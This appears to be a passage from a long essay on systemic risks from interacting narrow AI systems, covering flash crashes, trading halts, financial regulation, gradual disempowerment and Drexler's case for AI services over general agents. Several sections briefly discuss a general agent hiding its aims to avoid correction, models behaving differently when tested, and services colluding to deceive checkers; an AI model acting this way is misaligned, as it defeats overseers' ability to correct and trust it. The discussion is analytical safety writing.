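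Critch's post also contains a story that involves much less capable machines. Two countries build systems that detect attacks and automatically retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. A narrow detection program would be enough for this, but the disaster depends on a component failing to work as specified. In a second version, people who receive the false alarm launch the attack themselves, which suggests that the policy of massive retaliation matters more than the software.

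This story would meet the condition better if each system correctly detected the other side's alert level and set its own slightly higher. The levels would then climb, as the booksellers' prices did, without either system malfunctioning. This would still become a catastrophe only if people had set the highest level to trigger an attack.

### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a different reason why owners and citizens might lose out. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. A government that depends on taxing workers has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If AI did most of the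 work, much of this reason would disappear.

States that live mainly on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxes from their citizens, and they can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. This supports the claim that governments respond less to people they don't need. It is weaker evidence that a loss of control would be irreversible, because these states still rely on human soldiers, police and officials.

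Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to drift away from human interests even if no AI system seizes power and every system does what its local specification requires. They also argue that one institution may be unable to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. People could then afford to live, but they would depend on the state for their money while the state no longer depended on them.

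The early results of automation might look good. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. People might also stay rich while losing influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

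Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat technology as the main actor and include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Societies also produce resistance through protest, political conflict and changing attitudes. He finds it implausible that people would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, especially given how often they have shaped and redirected earlier technologies.

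This is a fair criticism of the emphasis, but it overlooks part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. They do not estimate whether that influence would be stronger than the resistance. New York and California restricted shared pricing software within about three years of the first wave of lawsuits over rents, so opposition can work when the harm is visible and the victims know who they are. But it can also fail, as it did when the Māori fought the British and still lost much of their influence over New Zealand.

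Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe. He expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could set off abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, because people act on their interpretation of events. A false rumour, for example, can cause a run on a healthy bank.

Kulveit and colleagues say their account depends on how widely AI can replace people. They contrast AI with earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic and left people to move into more complex work. Labour's share of US GDP stayed near 60% for over a century during this period, which is fairly good evidence that automating one task at a time does not remove people's economic power. However, a large enough collection of specialised systems might cover most tasks. As long as some essential work still needs people, they can refuse to do it. With only narrow systems,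 people might lose influence over particular things, such as what they read or how much rent they pay, but keep their influence over society as a whole.

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society until a shock causes collapse. This does not require AI to replace most workers. Jedlička describes Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario as a combination of manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. It does not tie the risk to a particular level of AI competence, but in the pathway it models, AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford to live, which again assumes very broad abilities.

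Narrow tools are enough to produce much of the perfect storm scenario, including its surveillance and unstable markets. However, some of the harm comes from people who deliberately misuse those tools, and some of the manipulation comes from general assistants. Without deliberate misuse and general agents, the scenario is that markets, supply chains and media each become somewhat more fragile before a shock hits them all.

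Small disruptions could still matter a great deal. Suppose a society collapses only if five separate systems fail in the same crisis, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing. All five then fail in one crisis out of 100,000. If small disruptions raise each chance to 30%, all five fail in about one crisis out of 400, which is 243 times as often. Repairing weak points lowers the risk in the same way, so the size of the risk depends on whether repairs keep up with the damage.

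## Safeguards that act on the whole system

A firm can repair only the faults that its own tests reveal. Suppose a fund's program sells $10 million of shares for every 1% that the market falls, and sales of $100 million push the market down by 1%. A tester who feeds the program a 1% fall sees a $10 million sale, which would lower the market by only another 0.1%. If five funds use the same rule, each fall triggers sales that cause another fall half as large, and an initial fall of 1% grows to 2%. With nine funds it grows to 10%, and with eleven the market keeps falling. If half the buyers leave, five funds are enough to keep it falling. The tester sees the same $10 million sale in every case, so the test can't reveal the danger, which depends on how many other funds use the rule and how many buyers are waiting.

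No fund can work this out without knowing its rivals' rules. A safeguard therefore has to act on something the funds share, such as the exchange, or come from an authority that can observe all of them.

### Price limits and pauses

A circuit breaker pauses trading, or another automated process, when a measure such as price crosses a set limit. US exchanges had one for the whole share market during the crash of May 2010, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger it, and the five-second pause that helped end the crash applied only to futures. From June 2010 the exchanges paused trading in individual large-company shares whose prices moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing these pauses with a rule called limit up-limit down.

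The rule bans trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% either side for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. If a large company's share has averaged $40, its band runs from $38 to $42, and an order to sell at any price gets at least $38 or doesn't trade. This rule would have prevented anyone from selling Accenture shares for one cent. If sellers are offering shares at $38 and the market stays stuck there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

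A separate rule stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The current version of this rule first stopped trading in March 2020, and did so on four days that month.

A trading pause gives slower buyers time to arrive but leaves the programs' rules unchanged. With the eleven funds above, the gain is 1.1. If a pause attracts enough buyers that it takes $200 million of sales to move the market by 1%, the gain drops to 0.55 and the market soon stops falling. If the buyers don't come, the gain is still 1.1 when trading resumes.

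The evidence on trading pauses is mixed. In a 2019 study of Nasdaq order data, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that the pauses adopted after the flash crash tended to break price trends and helped traders find a new price. But prices became more volatile after a pause, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause.

That last effect can be dangerous, because people who fear being locked in may rush to sell before the limit is reached. On January 4, 2016, China's exchanges introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall in the main index and a full closure after 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on January 7, when the market was open for less than half an hour. The authorities then dropped the rule. Chinese shares might have fallen anyway, but the small gap between the limits probably made the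 rush worse. A US industry working group that reviewed the halts of March 2020 found no significant rush of this kind, though its members included the exchanges that run the system.

### The morning of August 24, 2015

An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares or other assets, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrageurs keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

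On August 24, 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, US investors placed many sell orders before trading began. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, so arbitrageurs could not tell exactly what the shares held by exchange-traded funds were worth. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell by about 8% in the first few minutes. The iShares Core S&P 500, which tracks the same index, was at one point down by about a quarter. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses under the limit up-limit down rule that day, in 471 funds and shares.

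The pauses interfered with arbitrage. Nobody could buy an underpriced fund while its trading was paused, and an arbitrageur who bought one could not sell the whole basket while some of its shares were paused. This made buying the fund riskier, so fewer people would buy it at a price near the basket's value.

Pauses also slowed the recovery, because the bands limit rises as well as falls. Suppose a fund's basket is worth $95, but sellers so outnumber buyers that the fund opens at $65. In 2015 the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes, so a large fund could move 10% before reaching its limit. If the price can rise only 10% between pauses, it stops at $71.50, $78.65 and $86.52 before it returns to $95. The three pauses take 15 minutes, during which anyone who sells at the market price gets far less than the basket is worth.

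Limit up-limit down is itself a narrow rule, which reacts to the price of one security and ignores whether related securities are trading. Each pause that morning followed the rule, but together the pauses contributed to the gap between the funds' prices and the value of their holdings. It is hard to say how much of the damage the pauses caused, because late openings and orders to sell at any price had already pushed some funds far below their value.

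The market-wide rule did not trigger. The S&P 500 never showed a 7% fall, probably because its calculation still used Friday's closing prices for companies that had not opened. The exchanges have since changed how they reopen a paused security. If orders are too unbalanced to produce a price near the last one, the pause continues and the permitted price range widens in steps.

### Auctions that remove the reward for speed

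Trading pauses take effect after prices have moved. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a permanent change to how exchanges match orders. An ordinary exchange processes messages one at a time as they arrive, so a trader can profit by being a millionth of a second faster than anyone else. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price.

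Suppose a market maker offers shares at $10.01, and public news raises their value to $10.10. Ten fast traders try to buy at the old price while the market maker tries to cancel its offer. If all eleven are equally fast, the market maker cancels in time only one time in eleven. Otherwise it loses nine cents a share, and it recovers such losses by quoting worse prices to everybody. Suppose instead that trades happen only in auctions held every tenth of a second. A trader who is a thousandth of a second faster than the market maker then gains only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of a second before an auction, which is 1% of the time. Even then, the ten traders have to outbid one another, so the price moves close to $10.10.

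These races seem to be costly. In a 2022 paper, Budish and two economists at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Matteo Aquilina and Peter O'Neill, studied message records from the London Stock Exchange and found about one race a minute for each large company's shares. They estimated that ending the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity by 17%.

It is less clear that batch auctions would prevent a crash. They might encourage market makers to keep more orders in the book by making fast traders less of a threat. But with an auction every tenth of a second, the 15 seconds in which high-frequency traders passed E-minis among themselves in 2010 would still have contained 150 auctions. The mutual fund's program, which reacted to volume minute by minute, would have sold in much the same way. Exchanges also have little reason to adopt batch auctions, because they earn money by selling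 fast connections and data. Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions for years but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

### Simulating everyone at once

An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank would survive a bad scenario. In an exercise completed in 2024, the Bank of England tested about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms together. The firms described how they would respond to a market shock, then responded again after learning the combined effect of everyone's actions. The exercise showed that some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not plan to make, which neither side could have found out alone.

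The Bank is now trying to do something similar for AI. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused it of a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She agreed that stress tests were useful and pointed to the Bank's scenario analysis, but did not promise a separate AI test. She also described simulations, run with partners abroad, of the conditions under which AI trading agents might herd. In his Reuters report on the letter, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), Bruce explained that the concern was behaviour that could amplify selloffs.

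Breeden's June 2026 speech *Agents of change* names the partners in Project Logos as Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project has agents built on language models manage portfolios in an artificial market to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

A simulation of this kind could reveal a run like the one in the *Ex Machina* experiment, where learning programs all left a fund together, but it could also miss one. Collusion between pricing programs mostly broke down with unfamiliar partners, so results may depend on which programs interact, and a simulation can't include the ones that actually trade with each other while firms keep them secret. Breeden also notes that some advanced models behave differently in tests than in real use. Project Logos studies language models, so its results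 may not apply to the specialised forecasting models that funds already run.

She also raises the possibility of building public goals into agents' own targets, which would work like the toll on Pigou's narrow road. If a charge for selling into a falling market led each of the eleven funds to sell $4 million per 1% fall instead of $10 million, the gain would drop from 1.1 to 0.44. But a fund that adopted the charge alone would sell later than its rivals and get worse prices, so a regulator would probably have to impose it on all of them. The regulator would also need a measure of harmful selling, which programs could learn to evade.

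Breeden's other idea is a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that would limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". The Bank is exploring this but has not adopted it. Limiting the guardrail to faulty models would be a problem, because the eleven funds' programs could keep the market falling without any of them being faulty. With a trigger based on prices, no one would have to decide within seconds whose program was to blame. Switching off only the AI systems could also remove buyers, much as trading firms' automatic pauses did on May 6, 2010.

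### What financial authorities have warned about

Warnings have gradually moved from specialised trading models to general agents. In May 2024 Jonathan Hall was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the whole financial system. His *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes an imaginary neural network called Val that trades on gaps between an asset's price and its fair value. One of his two worries about such programs is that a single network might misread a tiny change in prices and suddenly switch from buying to selling. For this he recommends built-in stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch.

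Hall also worries that Val and its competitors might all trade alike. Once firms agree on the best design, he argues, nobody will have a financial reason to fund alternatives, and markets will lose the variety that comes from people's different limitations. Stop limits would not solve this, since similar programs might reach them together. Hall called his view an intuition and said he was not seeing these risks in the market. Val does not quite fit the definition of a narrow optimizer, because Hall imagines that its training would make it "a simulation of the market".

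In October 2025, Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, although herding was a potential one (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In an April 2026 letter, Breeden made a similar judgment about generative and agentic AI but added that the risks could grow quickly. Her June speech was mainly about agents that can carry out a chain of actions on their own. She said these agents could make a crisis worse if they reacted in the same way to the same triggers.

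In November 2026, Hall warned more specifically that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Specialised agents could pose all three dangers, as could general ones. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cited recent incidents as evidence of how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. The FPC thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each system works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

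These statements don't contradict Hall's view of October 2025, because most of them concern what could happen. The FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions. In response to another question, 46% reported agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% agents with conditional autonomy and 2% agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) puts the number of full responses at 105, so 2% is about two firms. The survey counts firms and doesn't measure how much they trade.

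A finding of no systemic AI risk also leaves out some of the risk from firms making the same decision. The Bank's November report describes hedge funds that use borrowed money and follow similar strategies in many countries' government bond markets. Some of them contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs by cutting their positions. This resembles August 2007, but the report treats it as a problem of borrowing and similar strategies, whether people or models chose the trades.

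Most rules that authorities have proposed for AI still apply to one firm at a time. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began consulting on good practices for adopting AI. According to Business Quarter, the 12 practices cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, a 2025 paper on AI, likewise relies on firm-level controls to reduce the risks when banks and insurers use AI in their core decisions. Such controls can catch a badly built model, but the tester in the eleven-fund example would pass every program.

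Under its critical third parties regime, the UK can also oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on. As of April 2026 the Treasury had not used this power, although ministers expected to name the first suppliers that year. The regime deals with failures and disruptions of a supplier's service, so it would help if a shared AI provider went offline. It is less suited to a provider whose model runs smoothly but gives every client the same bad forecast.

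### What EU law counts as systemic risk

Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model to the products built on it. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk counts only if the most advanced models make it considerably greater than weaker models already do, so a large risk that both pose equally would not qualify.

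Interacting narrow models fall outside this category because none of them is a general-purpose model. Their failures also tend to spread from one firm's program to another's, rather than down a chain from a model to its users. The code of practice for the Act lists four specific systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Act's separate high-risk category includes narrow models that score loan applicants or sort job applications, but it does not cover trading algorithms. For the systems it does cover, the Act mainly requires each provider to assess its own.

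The Digital Services Act comes closer to a system-wide safeguard for social media. It applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the spread of illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and minors. The assessments must consider the design of recommendation systems, so they cover engagement-ranking models, however narrow. The European Commission also lists Google Maps as a very large platform, but traffic congestion is not one of the law's named risks.

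Financial law covers systemic risk most broadly. The regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the wider economy, whatever the cause. A crash among simple trading programs is therefore a systemic risk under financial law, but not under the AI Act. EU trading rules also require firms to test their algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once, and exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

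The remaining gap is mostly outside finance and large platforms. No comparable EU rule requires anyone to study how ordering programs, car chargers or repricing tools interact, though competition law can apply to some pricing software. Hacker and colleagues propose that the AI Act define systemic risk by its effects and decide separately which companies have duties. That would improve the definition, but a model's builder often cannot observe the other programs the model will interact with. A grid operator or market regulator is usually better able to do so.

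### Harm that builds up too slowly for a pause

A pause needs a trigger, someone with the power to stop the process, and a state in which it can safely wait. A stock exchange has all three, but its limit up-limit down rule can still miss a steady decline. If a share falls by 1% every minute, its price stays only about 2.5% below its average over the previous five minutes, so it never reaches the 5% limit even though it loses 45% of its value in an hour.

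Comparing the price with a fixed starting point, as the market-wide rule does, would catch the slide. When harm is slow, people often disagree about what the starting point should be. US insurers treat hospital bills from before the recent rise in billed complexity as normal, while the makers of coding software say the old records were incomplete. A limit on the share of cases billed at the highest complexity would trigger whichever side is right.

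There may also be no safe way to pause a system while regulators investigate. Hospitals, for example, can't stop billing for a month. A social media company could switch to showing the newest posts first, but in the 2020 election experiment this feed showed users more untrustworthy content. After the flash crash, exchanges could put some traders back roughly where they had been by cancelling the most extreme trades, but nobody can reverse the years a publisher has spent hiring writers and choosing stories to suit a ranking rule.

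Regulators can instead change the rules permanently, as recent US laws on shared pricing software do, or review a system at fixed dates. The Digital Services Act requires a risk assessment at least once a year, whether or not anything seems wrong. A yearly review can catch a slow trend if it compares each year's results with those of the same earlier year, but someone has to start collecting data before the trend begins.

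## Whether a world of AI services is safer than a general agent

Circuit breakers and system-wide stress tests take the existing mix of AI systems as given, but developers also choose what to build. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that a large enough collection of specialised systems could do everything people want from advanced AI without a general agent, and that this would be safer than building one.

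### A collection of services in place of a single mind

In this picture, a service performs a task of limited scope and duration. A translation system takes text in one language and returns it in another, and then the task is over. It may need to know a lot about history or chemistry to translate well, but it uses that knowledge only for translating. A service can therefore know far more than a narrow optimizer and still have an equally narrow job.

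The limits matter because of an older argument about dangerous AI. Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like survival and resources, which help with almost any long-term goal. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals that extend into the future. A system whose task ends with a translated sentence gains nothing by acquiring more computers. He adds that developers who optimize a system for speed and low cost also remove computation that doesn't serve the task, so the system has none to spare for planning to take over the world.

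Drexler also separates AI development from the systems it produces. He describes AI research as many tasks, such as designing models, preparing training data and testing the results, each gradually automated by separate tools. AI could then improve very quickly without any program changing itself, whereas in the older picture one system rewrites itself until it far surpasses people. Since these tools could build new services on request, the services together could eventually do whatever a general agent could. Agents would therefore be optional, and Drexler sees little practical reason to build a risky one.

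He meant this partly as a description of how AI was developing and partly as advice. The description has held up less well than the advice. In 2023 he wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarise and write code. He still thought his account fitted, because companies adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions. But using adapted general models weakens the safety argument, because a language model used as a translator might be able to start planning a cyberattack if somebody changed its instructions, which a program built only to translate can't do.

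### Harm without a rogue agent

Drexler expects perverse interactions among AI services to be "a routine occurrence". He hopes that researchers will learn from the small ones, because large failures usually come after smaller failures of the same kind.

That is plausible when a system changes gradually. Each new fund that sells into a falling market makes the fall somewhat worse, so anyone watching would see the danger increase before the eleventh fund joined. But if half the buyers leave in one afternoon, a market with only five such funds goes from being fairly stable to falling continuously, with no smaller failure in between.

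Limiting a task does not limit its effects. The sell program in the flash crash met Drexler's definition of a well-behaved service because it had one order to complete and no goal beyond it, but its selling contributed to the crash.

He also expects competition to push companies to leave fast decisions, including trades, to AI, while people keep making the slower strategic ones by choosing from options that AI suggests. Decisions were divided this way in the flash crash. People at the mutual fund decided to hedge, programs decided when to trade, and the programs' decisions caused most of the damage. Human control of strategy may protect a company from an AI that tries to take control of it, but it does little to prevent harmful interactions among the programs that carry out the strategy.

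Competition can also produce services that people welcome but that harm them, such as addictive games or news that spreads whether or not it is true. Other trends develop more slowly, without any program planning them. Owners keep and copy useful software, pay to protect it, and use the profits to buy more computers, so the economy as a whole tends to preserve and expand its AI systems. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light, and warns against mistaking them for the will of an agent. The distinction is sound, but a tropism can still be hard to reverse. Hospitals, for example, have reason to keep buying coding software even though no copy of it seeks to spread.

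### The case that services are safer

Simple services do not resist correction. When profnath's price for the fly book dropped back to normal, bordeebook's program lowered its price too, and the spiral ended. A general agent with a long-term goal might recognise that a correction would stop it from reaching that goal, and hide its aims until nobody could correct it. A repricing rule has no representation of its owner or of being tested, so its behaviour in a test is good evidence of its behaviour in use, as long as the test includes the other programs it will interact with.

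Repairs are also easier when each part has a known job. Engineers can restore an earlier version of one service, restrict the information it receives, or replace it with a competing one. They can also have one service propose a plan and several others look for faults in it. Drexler thinks such checks could work even if no single system is trustworthy, because a deception would succeed only if all of them took part. He says collusion is difficult when there are many different systems, when they make choices once instead of repeatedly, and when they can't observe one another's actions.

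Pricing experiments fit this list surprisingly well. Calvano and colleagues' programs operated under the opposite conditions, with two learners of the same kind that interacted repeatedly and could see each other's last price. They learned to keep prices high, though less successfully when there were four of them.

AI services that are prevented from colluding can still make the same mistakes. The learning programs in the *Ex Machina* experiment could not observe one another's choices, but they still withdrew from the fund together because they used the same learning rule.

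The pooled learning that Drexler describes makes this problem worse. He points out that a thousand self-driving cars can share their experience, so that a mistake one car makes can be corrected in all of them. A bad update would reach all thousand cars just as quickly. Cars from ten independent developers would be less likely to fail together, but each developer would have less experience to learn from. Companies that compete on price may therefore not want the diversity that makes services good at checking one another.

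### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Suppose a hospital uses one service that can read patient records but can't contact anyone outside the hospital, and another that can email anyone but can't open the records. Neither can leak a record by itself. But if the first saves its summaries in a folder that the second uses to compile newsletters, together they can leak records without either exceeding its permissions.

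Engineers knew about this problem long before AI services. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The most probable explanation was that the legs jolted as they unfolded, sensors recorded the jolt as a touchdown, and the software later shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs moved as expected, and the software met its written requirements, which did not mention the jolt.

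Testing parts in pairs helps but isn't enough. Three fast chargers that each draw 40 kilowatts will overload a transformer rated at 100, although any two won't. A hundred services form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test. Feedback also makes testing harder, since two lending models can each look stable and accurate when tested alone but drive up defaults together.

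Safe systems are still possible. Engineers often limit each part so that the total stays safe, such as 33 kilowatts for each of the three chargers. But somebody has to know how many parts there are and act when a fourth charger is added. An engineer has that job within one company's product, but among competing companies usually nobody does unless a law or contract assigns it.

For the same reason, shutting down any one system may not stop the harm. Suppose a court asks which of the eleven funds caused a crash. One fund alone would have turned a 1% fall into about 1.1%, too little to cause the crash. But if any one fund were removed, the other ten would still keep the market falling. The usual legal test asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant, and for every fund the answer is yes. Courts have developed exceptions for such cases, but these are difficult to apply to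 thousands of programs. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this a "problem of many hands" and doubt that centralised oversight of large groups of AI agents will always be possible. Grey and Segerie likewise consider traditional ways of assigning responsibility inadequate for harms that no single actor intended.

When people depend on a service, switching it off is disruptive even if everyone knows what to switch off. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The outage came from one defective part rather than a harmful interaction, but it shows that removing a cause quickly may not end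 the harm quickly. Doing without a service would be harder still if it had replaced people whose skills the company no longer had.

### Which networks are prone to accidents

Some collections of services are more dangerous than others. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are eventually unavoidable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

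His main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Another instrument suggested there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. Both readings were normally good proxies for what the operators wanted to know, just as trading volume was normally a good proxy for liquidity.

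The table applies Perrow's two properties to AI services. His examples are from the book, and the counterparts are inferences.

| Type of system | Perrow's examples | Possible counterpart among AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Complex and tightly coupled | Nuclear plants, chemical plants | Trading programs in linked markets |
| Simple and tightly coupled | Dams, railways | Car chargers that share a transformer |
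| Complex and loosely coupled | Universities, research firms | Hospitals' coding software and insurers' reviewers |
| Simple and loosely coupled | Assembly lines, post offices | A translation service whose output a person reads |

The chargers can do damage quickly, but a grid operator can predict it by adding up their demand. Billing disputes are hard to predict but take weeks, which gives people time to argue and intervene. Trading programs can do damage that is both fast and hard to predict. How quickly problems spread through a supply chain can change, because a warehouse full of stock gives managers time to notice a bad order, and cutting that stock to save money leaves them less time.

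Perrow was also pessimistic about adding safety devices, since each one creates new interactions. In 1966 a metal plate that engineers had installed as a precaution in a reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The trading pauses of August 2015, which kept arbitrageurs from correcting prices, are a milder example.

Perrow's critics had good objections. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, spare capacity and a willingness to let junior staff halt an operation. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared both views with the history of US nuclear weapons. He found so many close calls that he sided largely with Perrow, although none had ended in an accidental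 nuclear explosion.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, objected that Perrow gave no reliable way to measure complexity or coupling. He also argued that the accident at Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, was foreseeable and that better management could have prevented it. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had made a similar mistake, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

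Hopkins's point about measurement seems right for complexity, which is easy to find in any system after it has failed. Coupling is easier to check beforehand, by comparing how long a fault takes to spread with how long people need to react. The Berkeley findings are less reassuring for AI services than for aircraft carriers, because a carrier has a captain and an airport has a control tower, but often no one has authority over all the programs that competing firms run. Perrow's theory also barely covers slow harm. Loose coupling gives people time to respond to a change in what publishers write or hospitals bill, but they may not agree that anything is wrong.

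### The two worlds compared

The table compares a world with only task-focused services to one in which a single general agent pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests. "Evidence" means documented cases support the entry, and "argument" means the entry rests on reasoning or models. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but humanity can recover, and existential if humanity could never recover.

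| | Services only | Misaligned general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of onset | Evidence: minutes in financial markets. Argument: years for a wider loss of control | Argument: possibly sudden, after a long period of useful work |
| Resistance to correction | Evidence: none from simple programs, some from people who profit from them | Argument: active, including deception |
| Visibility | Evidence: crashes are obvious, and slow harm is disputed | Argument: low until the agent is hard to stop |
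| Reversibility | Evidence: prices recovered after market crashes. Argument: harder once people depend on the services | Argument: possibly none |
| Who can stop it | Evidence: an exchange or regulator with authority over the whole system | Argument: the operator at first, and later perhaps nobody |
| Worst plausible scale | Argument: catastrophic, if several essential networks fail together | Argument: existential |

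The entries for services describe harms that have mostly been modest, whereas those for the agent describe an extreme case that nobody has observed.

Someone who mainly wants to avoid permanent disaster can reasonably prefer a world of services even if it has more accidents. Services alone would cause such a disaster only through a long chain of failures, and people could intervene at many points. But this preference assumes that a world of services would stay free of dangerous general agents.

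### Whether people would stop at services

In *Book Review*, his 2019 Slate Star Codex post on the proposal, Scott Alexander compared AI services to physical tools. A human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. He found the picture persuasive but had several doubts about whether intelligence would divide up as neatly.

Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to require a general understanding of the world. Drexler accepts this but says that a system can supply broad understanding as a service without having aims of its own. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. Systems that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds might develop goals along with skills. Finally, people think better partly because they choose what to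 read and whom to ask, and AI systems that make such choices may come to outperform those that don't.

He also expected commercial pressure toward agents, because an agent that acts by itself will probably achieve more than a service that only hands plans to a person to read and approve. Readers referred him to an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, who argues that agents will beat tools for this reason and because they can choose their own data and experiments.

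One commenter on Slate Star Codex expected trading programs to become agents first, since firms already let some of them learn from live data and a program whose trades move the market could benefit from modelling itself. David Krueger, who was studying the question for his doctorate, replied that developers have more control than this suggests, because they can build systems that optimize only for immediate results and so have no incentive to influence what happens later.

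Dou's simulated market supports both of them. The price bubbles didn't form when the speculators had no planning modules, but the planners made money from those bubbles, so a firm that gave up planning might give up profit.

By 2023 Drexler had moved somewhat closer to his critics. He wrote that language models might make general agents easier to develop than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He also wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably" in the world his model describes. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable team of task-focused systems.

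These views are compatible, because a dangerous agent can be a bad investment for almost everyone and still get built. Suppose 1,000 organisations have services good enough to build one, and each independently has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so. The chance that at least one does so within a year is about 63%. The world's safety then depends less on how attractive agents are than on what happens after the first one appears.

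Drexler answers that people would by then have very capable services for detecting and containing such an agent. That could work if the defenders have more computing power and start early. But a defence that must react faster than people can think would need automatic control over networks, and perhaps over weapons. It would be complex and tightly coupled, so it could itself cause the kind of accidents that Perrow described.

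### When services together amount to a general agent

It may also be hard to tell which of the two worlds we are in. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is general by itself. They call this patchwork AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One receives the request and divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs the code to analyse them.

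Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner and give an economic reason to expect such networks. Most jobs don't need the most capable model, so firms will use cheaper specialists and a program that sends each task to the right one. The network's ability might grow slowly as more agents join, or jump when somebody introduces a better way to assign tasks. There might be no clear moment when such a network arrives, and people might do some of the narrow jobs themselves while the network sets the objectives. They therefore suggest tracking which tasks groups of agents can solve that no single member can, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

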